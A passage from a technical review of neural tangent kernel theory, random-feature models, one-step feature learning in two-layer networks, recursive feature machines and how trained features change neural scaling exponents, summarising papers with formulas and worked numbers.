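S can be computed from the kernel matrix K of the training set as the trace of K(K + δI)^(-1). The estimate therefore needs no test labels and, unlike the "omniscient" formula, no knowledge of the target's coefficients. If the learned fractions add up to 80% of P, for example, the test error is about 25 times the training error.

As with any refitted output layer, the examples must not have been used to train the network that supplied the features. The formula predicts the error for given features but does not explain how pretraining produced them.

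### Equal exponents, opposite changes in the kernel

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, width and data have the same exponent because they limit the model in the same way, but a trained network can have similar exponents for different reasons. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss and Adam. The loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.5 both when they widened the network on a small, fixed dataset and when they enlarged the dataset for a small, fixed network. The variance-limited argument of Bahri and colleagues gives an exponent of one under these conditions, but Nikolaou and colleagues could not reproduce it. They suggest that different learning rates and initializations might be responsible.

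To look inside the networks, they computed two properties of the empirical NTK on test data. The trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, measures the overall size of the kernel. The effective rank measures how many eigenmodes matter. If p_k is the share of the trace that belongs to mode k, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k).

Ten equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 10, and a single dominant one gives a rank near 1.

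When test loss was lowest, the effective rank was higher in wider networks and lower in networks trained on more data. Wider networks also had a larger trace at initialization, but it did not grow faster relative to the fall in training loss. With more data, the initial trace was the same, but the trace grew faster by this measure. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that a wide network uses its capacity to learn along more directions, while a small network with plenty of data does better by discarding the less useful ones.

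Adding training data to a model with a fixed kernel would leave both quantities unchanged, so the drop in effective rank comes from feature learning. The kernel also kept changing during training, with its trace growing continuously. This fits the findings of Vyas and colleagues, although growth in the trace alone would speed up learning without changing the eigenmodes.

The researchers then looked for the width at which kernel behaviour takes over. In narrow networks, the effective rank increased as a power of the width, which they interpret as a sign of feature learning. Beyond a certain width it levelled off, and in most cases the relative growth of the trace during training began to shrink at about the same width. They call this the maximum width that supports feature learning, and estimate it at about 500 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. For comparison, the feed-forward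 layers in the language model Mistral-7B have a width of 14,336.

The comparison with language models is speculative, as Nikolaou and colleagues partly acknowledge, because they studied small datasets and networks with three or four layers. The transition is also gradual. Past it, the relative growth of the trace falls in proportion to width raised to the power −0.8 or −0.7, depending on depth, so a network ten times wider still has about a sixth of the growth. In the three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the two signs of the transition appeared at clearly different widths. Most importantly, the limit depends on the output scale, so the figure of 500 or 1,000 units applies to these training setups, not to networks in general.

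### Spectral position

Computing an empirical NTK is impractical for language models, where a single batch can have as many as 10^8 outputs. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, introduces a way to measure one useful property of the kernel without constructing it. This property, the spectral position, shows whether the loss is currently falling because of strong or weak eigenmodes.

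Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. For squared error, g is proportional to the prediction errors. Let q_k be the eigenvectors of the empirical NTK. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss L falls at the rate

|∇_θ L|² = Σ_k λ_k (g·q_k)².

The spectral position χ is the average eigenvalue, as a share of the trace, weighted by how much of the remaining error lies along each mode:

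χ = Σ_k [(g·q_k)²/|g|²] [λ_k/Σ_j λ_j].

If a kernel has two modes with 90% and 10% of the trace, χ is 0.9 when all the error is in the strong mode and 0.1 when all of it is in the weak one. Combining the two equations gives a formula that involves no individual eigenvalues:

χ = |∇_θ L|² / (|g|² Σ_j λ_j).

The numerator is the squared length of the ordinary training gradient, and |g|² comes directly from the outputs. The trace Σ_j λ_j is the sum of the squared lengths of the individual outputs' gradients, which would take too much computation for a language model. The method therefore multiplies the outputs by random signs, adds them up and computes the gradient of the sum. When the length of this gradient is squared, the products of different outputs' gradients cancel on average, leaving the sum of squares. Nikolaou and colleagues used ten sets of random signs per measured step and averaged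 over 50 steps, for an estimated error of about 3%. They measured only some of the steps, so they estimate that the extra computation was 27% of the training computation for stories and 39% for images.

They checked the method on a random-feature model with 5,000 ReLU features and Gaussian data. When the target's variance is spread over the modes in proportion to the eigenvalues, so that β = α, χ at initialization should be proportional to

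Σ_k k^(−2α) / (Σ_k k^(−α))².

The measured values followed this prediction for spectral exponents between 1 and 3.

The main experiments used small Llama 2-style transformers. Eight of them, with 1.2 million to 134 million parameters, learned to predict the next token in SimpleStories, a collection of two million short stories. Seven others, with about 100,000 to 12.5 million parameters, learned to predict the next pixel in greyscale CIFAR-5m images. Each model made one pass through its data. The loss followed a power law in model size, and the spectral position fell by orders of magnitude during training. Larger models reached lower positions, an ability the researchers call spectral reach. Among models with equal compute, those with lower test loss also tended to have a lower spectral position.

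A falling spectral position does not in itself distinguish a trained network from a kernel. In the random-feature model with unlimited width and data, the squared error obeys dE/dt = −2χE Σ_j λ_j. If E falls as t^(−p), it follows that

χ = p / (2t Σ_j λ_j).

For a fixed kernel, the spectral position therefore falls in inverse proportion to training time. The new result is that networks whose features change during training also move from strong modes to weak ones, at sizes where nobody could check this before. A direct calculation of the eigenmodes for the 3.8-million-parameter model, on part of the output for one story, showed only a moderate shift in the same direction.

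The effect of model size is harder to interpret. In smaller models, χ levelled off while training continued, and Nikolaou and colleagues take this as a limit on capacity. However, when a narrow random-feature model reaches its best fit to unlimited data, the gradient with respect to its weights vanishes but the output error does not, so χ goes to zero. Noise from small batches would keep χ above zero. The learning rate ranged from 0.01 for the smallest story model to 0.00015 for the largest, so the smaller models may have had noisier training. Nikolaou and colleagues did not vary the learning rate separately from model size, so this explanation remains open.

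In standard training, width also affects how strongly a network learns features, which could have produced the ordering by size. To test this explanation, the researchers trained image classifiers in a parameterization that keeps the strength of feature learning constant across widths. Larger models still reached lower spectral positions.

### Frozen and trained representations

To isolate the contribution of learned features, Nikolaou and colleagues froze all but the last layer of their Llama-type models and trained that layer from scratch, once with random lower layers and once with lower layers from a finished training run. Both versions are linear models with a fixed kernel, so any difference between them comes from the features. The trained features gave a lower spectral position at every model size, for both stories and images.

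Overfitting in some of the last-layer runs weakens this comparison because it lowers χ for reasons unrelated to weak modes. To reduce this effect, the researchers kept only the highest 10% of the values in each measurement window for both versions. This corrects the comparison fully only if both versions overfitted to the same extent.

Full training also differed from training on frozen random layers in the trace of the kernel, which rose when all layers trained but stayed constant, as it must, with frozen layers. The loss falls at a rate equal to the product of χ, |g|² and the trace, so a larger trace partly compensates for the weakness of the remaining modes. The increase offset roughly one order of magnitude of the fall in χ. A random-feature model has no such compensation, which may partly explain why trained networks have better exponents.

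The link to scaling exponents is still untested. Nikolaou and colleagues did not derive an exponent from the spectral position, and they say the mechanism still needs to be tested with controlled interventions. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but the transformers were trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. So χ describes where gradient descent would make progress from the current weights, which may not be where AdamW does.

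### A defence of the infinite-width kernel

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue from both width and depth that theorists have dismissed the NTK too quickly. On width, they argue that a hidden layer may change substantially as a whole even in the lazy regime. To test this, they trained a network with two hidden ReLU layers on part of text8, a standard text dataset, and compared the last hidden layer before and after training. The vector of activations moved by 4.9 on average at a width of 10,000 and by 10.6 at a width of 30,000.

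They also proved that training changes the inner product between the hidden representations of two inputs with probability one. The result is for networks whose last hidden layer has finite width and whose other hidden layers are infinitely wide, and they argue that the change persists as the last layer widens. In their view, this makes the division into "lazy" and "feature learning" regimes too simple.

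In the lazy limit, each unit's change should shrink as one over the square root of the width, which would keep the total change roughly constant. In the experiment, the total change more than doubled when the width tripled, and the largest change in any single unit rose from 0.096 to 0.138. These networks were apparently not approaching the lazy limit, so the measurements do not establish that networks learn useful features in that limit. The theorem is consistent with a constant NTK, because the inner product is a sum over all the units and grows with their number, so a finite change becomes a vanishing fraction of it.

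The argument about depth is stronger. Suppose the inputs to an infinitely wide ReLU network have unit length, and we rescale its kernel so that each input has a similarity of 1 with itself. As the number of layers L grows, the similarity between any two different inputs tends to 1/4, with a gap proportional to 1/L. Under a very deep kernel, all training examples are equally similar to a new input, so the prediction no longer depends on which of them are close. Researchers had previously taken this as a sign that the theory fails for deep networks.

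St-Arnaud and colleagues show that predictions can remain stable and informative if depth and training time suit the dataset. The depth should be at most of order 1/√(1−ρ), where ρ is the correlation that the first hidden layer assigns to a pair of neighbouring inputs, which gives about ten layers for ρ = 0.99. As the dataset grows, some inputs lie very close together and the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix approaches zero. Training should then stop well before a time equal to the inverse of that eigenvalue. In simulations with 128-dimensional inputs, a depth of five was enough to stabilize the smallest eigenvalue for large datasets.

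This answers the objection that depth makes the kernel useless, but not the objection about scaling exponents. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 had already shown that kernels with three or eight layers work reasonably well. The depth experiments, on synthetic data and MNIST, tracked the kernel's values and the size of its predictions but did not compare its test error with a trained network's.

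## Learning a single neuron: fixed features and one training step on the hidden layer

On images, the gap between a network and its kernel varies with the architecture and the preprocessing, and nobody can write down the target. Theorists can calculate the gap when the target is a single neuron,

y = g(u·x),

where the input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates, u is an unknown direction of length one, and g is a function of one variable. They call this a single-index target. A network with one hidden unit can represent it exactly, and gradient descent can find that unit. A random-feature model has to build the same function out of units that point in arbitrary directions.

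### Exponentially many features for a near-exact fit

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, start with the linear target u·x. A combination of N random linear features w_i·x can only match the part of u that lies in the span of the w_i, which on average has a fraction N/d of u's squared length. They prove that if N is at most d/2, the squared error is at least a quarter of the target's variance, except with a probability exponentially small in d. For d = 100, fifty random features therefore fail to learn a target that ordinary linear regression recovers exactly from 100 noiseless examples.

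For a ReLU neuron, max(0, w·x + b), the cost becomes exponential. The main theorem covers any features that first apply a random linear transformation to the input, which includes the units of deep random networks. For a suitable bias b, fitting the neuron with a squared error of 1/50 or less requires

N max|a_i| ≥ exp(cd)/(200 d⁴),

where the a_i are the output weights and c is an unspecified constant. Either the number of features or the size of the weights must therefore grow exponentially with d. A second theorem allows features of any kind, including kernel functions centred on the training points, but shows only that some neuron is hard to fit. The first theorem applies to a neuron pointing in any direction.

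The proof uses a triangle wave ψ(w·x), which rises and falls between −1 and 1 with a period of 4. If w has length d, typical inputs spread over many periods, so a small rotation of w gives a wave that is out of phase with the original. Waves in different directions are therefore almost uncorrelated. No fixed function can correlate with many mutually uncorrelated functions, so the average squared correlation between a fixed feature and a wave in a random direction is exponentially small. Unless a weighted sum of features has exponentially many terms or exponentially large weights, its correlation with the wave is also exponentially small, and its error stays close to the wave's variance, which is at least 1/6.

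The wave is also a sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons with different biases, plus a constant. If the features could fit each of these neurons accurately, adding up the fits would reproduce the wave. The features therefore cannot fit at least one of the neurons accurately. Since random features have no preferred direction, a neuron with the same bias is equally hard to fit in every other direction.

However, the theorem rules out only an efficient near-exact fit. The hard neuron has a weight vector of length d³, and rescaling it to length one makes the required squared error 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10^(−14) for d = 100. The theorem does not establish how good an efficient rough fit can be.

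### The degree limit

In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues answered this by splitting the target into polynomial parts of increasing degree. They drew d-dimensional inputs uniformly from a sphere of radius √d, which for large d is almost the same as drawing Gaussian coordinates. If the number of features N lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), a random-feature model with unlimited data learns the parts of degree k or lower but not the higher-degree parts.

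The same limit applies to the number of examples P when the width is infinite. With P well between d^k and d^(k+1), kernel ridge regression learns the parts of the target function up to degree k, and no method based on a rotation-invariant kernel, such as the NTK of a fully connected network, does better. A vanishing ridge penalty is enough to reach this limit.

The limit on the sum of the learned fractions explains why. There are roughly d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k, and a kernel without a preferred direction gives them all the same eigenvalue. When these polynomials greatly outnumber the examples, the kernel learns almost nothing of each and cannot concentrate on the few that involve only u·x.

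The table below is for d = 100. The last column gives the error for a ReLU neuron without a bias, as a percentage of the neuron's variance, once a model has captured everything up to degree k.

| Degree k | Independent polynomials of degree k | d^k | Error left for a ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 27 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 10,000 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 1,000,000 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 100,000,000 | 1.4 |

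A ReLU neuron is thus easy to fit roughly but very hard to fit precisely. Tens of thousands of features and examples leave an error of about 3%, and halving that error takes millions. Other neurons can be much harder to fit, even roughly. If g(z) = z³ − 3z, whose Hermite expansion has no linear or quadratic part, a kernel does no better than predicting a constant until P approaches d³.

The theory predicts a staircase when error is plotted against the logarithm of N or P. For d = 100 the steps are gradual, since 1,000 examples are enough to learn up to 20% of the quadratic polynomials. In simulations with d between 20 and 100, random features did no better than a constant prediction on a quadratic function of all the inputs. Tangent features learned the quadratic function but failed on a cubic one. A tangent-kernel model with N hidden units has N times d features, so it can fit polynomials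 one degree higher than a random-feature model of the same width can. With the same number of parameters, the two models can fit polynomials up to the same degree.

Ghorbani and colleagues also fitted the cubic target with a network whose hidden weights they had aligned with the coordinate axes, and its error was far lower. They chose those weights using their knowledge of the target, so the comparison shows that a network of this size can represent the function, but not whether training would find it.

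### Inputs with the right structure

The degree limit seems to imply that kernels should fail on images, which have hundreds or thousands of input values, yet some kernels do well on them. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, resolved the conflict by dropping the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions. In their model, the target depends on r of the d directions. The inputs have variance v in each of those directions and variance 1 in the others, with v above 1. The degree limit still holds if one replaces d by the effective dimension

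d_eff = max(r, d/v).

Suppose that d = 100 and the target depends on five directions. If v is close to 1, learning the cubic part of the target takes on the order of a million examples. With v = 4, the effective dimension is 25 and the number of examples drops to about 16,000. With v = 20, the number of examples falls to 125, as it would for a kernel restricted to the five relevant directions. These figures indicate only the scale of the effect, since the theorem describes the limit of large d.

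The large variance makes up for the kernel's lack of a preferred direction, because polynomials in the low-variance directions then take up little of the kernel's limited capacity.

A trained network needs this help less. The same paper cites a proof that gradient descent on a single hidden unit learns a single-neuron target from about d log d examples, or roughly 460 for d = 100, ignoring the constant factor. In simulations with 1,024 inputs, 16 relevant directions and a polynomial target of degree four, a two-layer network had a much lower error than the kernel, and its error depended less on v, though it still increased as v fell. The theory does not explain this increase, because for networks it only bounds the error achievable with the best choice of weights.

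To test the idea on images, Ghorbani and colleagues added noise to the high-frequency part of every training and test image in Fashion-MNIST. The noise evens out the variances, while most of the information about the label stays in the low frequencies. On the original images, a two-layer network, its linearized versions and their kernels had similar accuracies. As the noise increased, all of them got worse, but the network lost accuracy much more slowly. In a second test, they replaced the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of the same mean and covariance, which forces a model to rely on low-variance directions. The kernels again deteriorated faster, both on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional architecture.

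In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, however, whitening the images made the variances more equal and improved the kernels. One explanation is that the labels depend partly on directions of moderate variance, which a kernel on unprocessed images learns too slowly. A model with only two levels of variance, in which all the relevant directions have the higher one, doesn't cover this case.

### One gradient step

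When the inputs have no helpful structure, the hidden layer must learn the relevant direction, and a single large gradient step can be enough to start. First, one gradient step on P_0 examples updates the hidden weights while the output weights a_i stay at their initial values. The hidden weights are then frozen, and ridge regression fits the output weights to fresh examples. This second stage is an ordinary random-feature model, except that its features are no longer purely random.

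Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyzed the step for the network f(x) = (1/√N) Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x). Its initial output weights are of order 1/√N, so f is close to zero at the start. A step of size η changes the weight vector of unit i by

η a_i (1/P_0) Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ)) σ'(w_i·x_μ) x_μ.

Here f(x_μ) is negligible. The slope σ' varies from one example to the next, but for a randomly chosen w_i the variation has almost nothing to do with the labels, so its average μ_1 can take its place. The change is then approximately

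η μ_1 a_i h, with h = (1/P_0) Σ_μ y_μ x_μ.

The vector h is the same for every unit, so all the weight vectors move along one line, by amounts that depend on a_i. The gradient is therefore nearly a rank-one matrix. Ba and colleagues proved that the relative error of this approximation shrinks as 1/√P_0, up to logarithmic factors.

With unlimited data, h points exactly along u. Let s_1 be the average of z g(z) and s_2 the average of g(z)², where z is a standard Gaussian variable. The average of yx is then s_1 u, and a finite sample adds noise in the other directions. In the formulas of Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, the squared overlap between the direction of h and u is

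s_1² / (s_1² + s_2 d/P_0).

When the target is the sign of u·x in 100 dimensions, the overlap is about 0.1 for a random unit, 0.62 after one training step on 100 examples, and 0.93 after one step on 1,000.

### The size of the step

How useful the new direction is depends on the step size η. Ba and colleagues let N, d and the number of examples grow in proportion. In this regime, the degree limit prevents any fixed rotation-invariant kernel from learning more than the linear part of the target. They compared two step sizes.

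With η of order one, the shared component of each weight vector has a length of about 1/√N. If N is large, it changes the input to each unit so little that the unit responds linearly. The components add up over all the units, so the weight matrix can still acquire one singular value that stands apart from the rest, with a singular vector that overlaps with u. This happens if

η μ_1 √(s_1² + s_2 d/P_0) > (N/d)^(1/4).

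Such a step lowers the test error for any ratios of N, d and P, as long as σ and g both have a linear part, though the improvement disappears when N/d becomes very large. The network is still equivalent to a noisy linear model and cannot beat the best linear predictor. This equivalence holds for any fixed number of such steps, though in simulations it could break down with longer training.

When η is of order √N, the shared component is about as long as the initial weight vector, which matches the scaling that lets infinitely wide networks learn features. Each unit now computes σ(w_i·x + c_i u·x), where c_i is of order one and w_i·x acts as a random shift. Averaging over many units with similar c_i gives a smoothed copy of σ that is nonlinear in u·x. If some smoothed copy matches g with squared error τ, the refitted network has error at most 10τ plus terms that vanish as P/d grows.

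For some pairs of σ and g, this bound is below the test error of every linear predictor. If both are the error function, an S-shaped curve, then τ is zero and the test error falls as d/P. If both are tanh, some error may remain, but it is below the linear limit. For many other pairs, τ is too large for the bound to be useful, and Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation usually takes more than one step. Cui and colleagues cite later work on intermediate step sizes, for which the network learns a polynomial of limited degree along u. The degree is higher for larger steps.

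### Random features plus a spike

Ba and colleagues proved only an upper bound on the error for the large step. Cui and colleagues calculated the error itself by modelling the trained layer as "spiked" random features, which are random weight vectors, each with an added component (the spike) along a line they all share.

To solve the model, they extended the Gaussian replacement of the nonlinearity that Mei and Montanari used. Let z be the input's coordinate along the spike. For a given z, they replace the output of unit i by

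μ_0(z) + μ_1(z) w_i·x + μ_*(z) × noise.

Because the three coefficients now vary with z, the network can learn curved functions of z but only linear functions of the other coordinates. Solving a system of equations for about a dozen averages gives the test error for a given step size, width and number of examples in each stage. The derivation uses the replica method and treats the part of the gradient outside the spike as random.

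The formulas closely matched simulations of two-layer networks with 2,000 inputs, tanh units and either a tanh or a sine target. For the sine target, the best linear predictor has an error equal to 15% of the variance. Random features at initialization had a clearly higher error, but one large step with enough examples brought the network's error below 15%. Even a weak spike made a considerable difference. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025) extends the analysis to inputs drawn from structured mixtures of Gaussians.

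The equations also show why the error does not go to zero. Suppose all the initial output weights are equal and the first stage has unlimited data, so that the spike lies exactly along u. The refitted network can still approximate g only with combinations of two functions, μ_0(z) and z μ_1(z). Changing the step size alters the shape of these functions but does not add a third. If the initial output weights take m different values, units with different values move by different amounts, and the network generally has 2m functions to combine. More varied initial output weights therefore let the network learn a wider range of targets.

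### More directions and higher degrees

When the target depends on several directions, one step with a number of examples proportional to d finds only one direction, as Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues proved in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (2023). This is because h estimates the average of yx, which is a single vector however many directions the target has. If the target has no linear part, as with g(z) = z² − 1, that average is zero and h contains only noise.

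With more data, one gradient step can reveal more than one relevant direction. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, study polynomial targets of degree p that depend on r directions. They first subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels. The largest remaining term in the gradient for a ReLU unit is proportional to Hw_i, where w_i is the unit's initial weight vector and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. H maps every vector into the space of relevant directions, and because the w_i differ, the units spread out over that space instead of moving along a single line. Weight decay, set to match the step size, removes the initial weights. The second stage is then a random-feature model in r dimensions rather than d.

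The term Hw_i is smaller than the linear term by a factor of about √d, and separating it from the sampling noise takes about d² examples. In total, the method needs on the order of

d²r + d r^p

examples, where a fixed kernel needs d^p. For a polynomial of degree four along a single direction in 100 dimensions, this is about 10,000 examples instead of 100 million, without constant factors. With fresh data for the second stage, the second term drops to r^p.

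Damian and colleagues tested this with ten-dimensional inputs and a target whose variance came half from a quadratic term and half from a degree-four term, both along one direction. Random features and the tangent kernel learned only the quadratic term. The one-step network learned both, even with 100 hidden units. The network can also reuse the direction it has learned. After the first stage on at least d² examples, refitting the output layer to a cubic function of the same direction took a number of examples that does not depend on d, whereas a kernel would need about d³.

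The method requires the target's quadratic part to involve all the relevant directions, so that H has rank r. Damian and colleagues show that this condition is necessary by considering targets that are Hermite polynomials of degree p along an unknown direction. Two such targets with directions u and u' have correlation (u·u')^p, which is about d^(−p/2) for random directions. Gradient descent on squared error uses the target only through averages of the label times some function of the input. A learner limited to such averages can hardly distinguish the two targets. They conclude that it needs at least about d^(p/2) examples, or a million for d = 100 and p = 6. This last step is heuristic because it treats sampling noise as if an adversary had chosen it.

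The bound holds for multiple steps too, so repeating the step does not remove the d^(p/2) requirement for a target with no low-degree part. This requirement is still far below the d^p of a fixed kernel. The theory also does not cover training the two layers together, which makes the features and output weights depend on each other.

### Kernels that re-estimate their features

A kernel machine can also find the relevant directions without a hidden layer or backpropagation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced recursive feature machines for this purpose in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). The kernel contains a matrix M that sets how much each direction counts when it compares two inputs. Training alternates between two operations. The first fits ordinary kernel regression with the current M. The second computes the average gradient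 outer product of the fitted function f,

G = (1/P) Σ_μ ∇f(x_μ) ∇f(x_μ)ᵀ,

and sets M to a power of G, commonly the square root, as *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes.

This works for a single-index target g(u·x) because its gradient, g'(u·x) u, is always parallel to u. If the fit were perfect, G would be proportional to uuᵀ and the next kernel would depend only on the inputs' components along u. An imperfect fit also helps. Suppose the average squared gradient is 1 along u and 0.01 along each of the other 99 directions. After the square root, M has an eigenvalue of 1 along u and 0.1 elsewhere. The kernel then behaves as if the inputs had ten times as much variance along u, which lowers the effective dimension from 100 to 10 by the formula for structured inputs. The method thus creates the alignment between inputs and target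 that ordinary kernels need the data to have already. It still depends on the first fit being good enough for its gradients to be larger along u than along other directions.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed the same matrix as a description of what trained networks learn. They found that in fully connected networks, the average gradient outer product with respect to a layer's input correlates strongly with WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix. The correlation was stronger in settings where theorists expect feature learning, such as networks with finite width or small initial weights. The one-step analysis gives a simple example, since after a large step WᵀW has a large component along uuᵀ.

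Recursive feature machines have since become practical tools. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) reports that their successors achieve state-of-the-art results on tabular data, and that they are also used to monitor and steer AI models. The paper analyzes a version with linear predictors and noisy data. A linear predictor has the same gradient at every input, so G follows directly from the fitted coefficients, and one can track M exactly from one round to the next.

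## Two-layer models with trained features: how the exponents change

A scaling law concerns a target with many parts of decreasing strength, so finding one direction captures only part of the target. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) extended their fixed-feature model of training time, which has power-law eigenvalues and targets, by training the features too. The error then falls as a steeper power of training time for some targets, while for others only the constant factor improves. The exponents α and β determine which case applies.

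### A linear network with trainable features

The new model also trains the matrix that combines the kernel's eigenmodes into N features. It is equivalent to a linear network with three sets of weights: a frozen random matrix that compresses the eigenmodes to N numbers, a trainable N-by-N matrix that starts as the identity, and trainable output weights. A parameter γ sets how fast the middle matrix learns, and setting γ = 0 gives the random-feature model.

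The frozen matrix lets training mix and rescale the N initial features but keeps it within the space they span. The error therefore depends on width, which is realistic, but the model cannot create features that the initial network lacks. Without the matrix, a single feature could align with the whole target and fit it exactly, so the error would not depend on width.

### Easy and hard targets

The gain from training the features depends on how large the weights must be to represent the target with the initial kernel. The squared weight on mode k must be proportional to the mode's variance divided by its eigenvalue, which is k^(−β)/k^(−α) = k^(α−β). Bordelon and colleagues call a target easy if the sum of these squared weights over all modes is finite, which requires β > α + 1. For a hard target the sum is infinite, so the infinitely wide network can approximate the target arbitrarily well,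 but its weights grow without bound as the error approaches zero.

In terms of the fixed-feature time exponent,

r = (β − 1)/α,

a target is easy if r is above 1 and hard if r is below 1. Real datasets seem to be hard. The exponents that Cui and colleagues estimated for images and superconductors give r between 0.09 and 0.30, and the ResNet kernel on CIFAR-5m gives 0.075.

On an easy target, the error falls as t^(−r) whether or not the features train. On a hard target, training the features raises the exponent from r to

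2r/(1 + r).

This nearly doubles a very small exponent, and the gain disappears as r approaches 1. In simulations with r = 0.4 and r = 1.2, at widths from 16 to 2,048, the error curves matched the theory's full equations.

### Where the new exponent comes from

At infinite width, training changes the kernel by adding a component along the target and multiplying all the eigenvalues by a common factor. This factor determines the new exponent. It grows at a rate roughly proportional to the remaining error, because a larger error produces larger gradients in the middle matrix.

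Suppose the error falls as t^(−p) with p below 1. The factor then grows as t^(1−p). Multiplying all the eigenvalues by this factor speeds up training by the same factor, so training for time t is equivalent to fixed-kernel training for a time proportional to t^(2−p). The error is therefore proportional to t^(−r(2−p)). This agrees with the assumption only if p = r(2 − p), which gives p = 2r/(1 + r). On an easy target, the error falls so fast that the factor levels off, and the exponent stays at r.

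With α = β = 1.5, training the features makes the error fall as t^(-1/2) instead of t^(-1/3), so halving it takes four times as much training instead of eight. The kernel grows as t^(1/2), and the number of learned modes grows in proportion to t instead of t^(2/3).

Bordelon and colleagues also find the new exponent by successive approximation. Estimating the kernel's growth from the fixed-feature error curve gives r(2 − r), or 0.56 in this example. This estimate is too high because faster learning reduces the error that drives the growth. Repeating the calculation with the updated error curve each time gives 0.48, then 0.51, and eventually converges to 0.5.

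This is a limited kind of feature learning. The common factor doesn't change the order of the modes, so a fixed kernel with a learning rate that grew as t^(1/2) would follow the same power law as long as gradient descent remained stable. Something similar happens in real networks. For example, the kernel trace of the small transformers of Nikolaou and colleagues grew during training.

The steeper law takes over only after a time of about γ^(−1/(1−p)). In the worked example this is γ^(−2), so halving γ delays the change fourfold. For r = 0.9 the exponent is −19, and halving γ delays the change by a factor of about 500,000. A network trained on a moderately hard target could therefore look like a kernel model throughout any practical training run.

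### Width, data and compute

The table gives the exponents for hard targets in the notation used here.

| Quantity | Fixed features | Trained features | With α = β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error against training time | (β−1)/α | 2(β−1)/(α+β−1) | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| Error against width | β−1 | β−1 | 0.50, unchanged |
| Error against reused examples | β−1 | β−1 | 0.50, unchanged |
| Best width against compute | 1/(1+α) | 2/(α+β+1) | 0.40 → 0.50 |
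| Error against compute | (β−1)/(1+α) | 2(β−1)/(α+β+1) | 0.20 → 0.25 |

Training the features leaves the width exponent unchanged, because N features can capture only about N modes, however training mixes them. A fixed set of P examples imposes the same kind of limit. The model therefore does not explain the better data exponents that Vyas and colleagues measured in trained networks, at least after long training on reused examples. It predicts a better data exponent only when each example is used once, because more data then also means more training steps.

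Trained features shift the best use of compute towards wider models, because each mode now takes less time to learn. In the worked example, it becomes best to increase width and training time by the same factor. Multiplying both by four takes 16 times the compute and halves the error, whereas halving the error with fixed features takes 32 times the compute.

The split is even whenever α + β = 3. With fixed features, an even split required α = 1, at the edge of the theory's range. If the split is even and the excess loss falls as C^(−0.18), as in the Chinchilla results, then β ≈ 1.36 and α ≈ 1.64, well inside the range. As with fixed features, this match is weak evidence for the theory, because two exponents were fitted to two numbers.

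### Tests on nonlinear networks

The best-controlled test used inputs on a circle, where the eigenmodes of the initial kernel are sine and cosine waves. Bordelon and colleagues trained four-layer networks of width 512 and set the difficulty by choosing how fast the target's Fourier coefficients fell. With ReLU units, they tested seven values of r from 0.10 to 1.50. They also varied α by raising the ReLU to different powers while keeping the target fixed. In both sets of runs, the error of these nonlinear networks followed the predicted slopes, including the lack of improvement for r above 1. The predictions used only the initial kernel and the target.

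The results on images were mixed. For a convolutional network trained on a million synthetic MNIST-style digits, r was 0.30, and the error followed the predicted exponent of 0.46. For the ResNets on CIFAR-5m, the theory raises the time exponent from 0.075 to 0.14, and halving the error should take about 15,000 times as much compute instead of a million times as much. The networks followed the new time law at first and then improved faster than it predicts, especially when feature learning was strong.

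The model therefore leaves out something about these networks. One clue is that the top eigenmode of the ResNet's kernel captured a growing share of the target during training, so the kernel changed shape as well as size. Bordelon and colleagues suggest extending the model to include features outside the span of the initial ones and different training dynamics for the feature matrix.

Bordelon and colleagues also tested the formula on a four-layer transformer trained on C4, a large collection of web text. They fitted an exponent to the loss in the lazy regime, applied the formula r(2 − r), and compared the prediction with a run in which features changed. The prediction matched "somewhat well" at early times. This is a weaker test than the others because the lazy exponent came from a fitted loss curve instead of the kernel's spectrum. The theory also assumes squared error, while the transformer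 used the usual language-model loss.

Another prediction is that if one architecture's kernel has a better time exponent than another's, its trained network should too, since 2r/(1 + r) increases with r. Kernels would then be useful for quickly comparing architectures, but Bordelon and colleagues say the prediction needs much more testing.

### Weight decay as feature selection

A linear network can rescale features it already has. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how a network finds features. It uses two architectures in which weight decay, a ridge penalty on the weights of all trained layers, becomes a penalty that favours sparse solutions.

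The first is a "diagonal" network, whose output is Σ_i a_i w_i x_i up to scaling, where a_i and w_i are trainable weights. Only the products θ_i = a_i w_i affect the output. For a given product, the smallest value of a_i² + w_i² is 2|θ_i|, so weight decay effectively penalizes the sum of the |θ_i|. Minimizing squared error with this penalty is the LASSO, a standard statistical method for finding the few inputs that matter.

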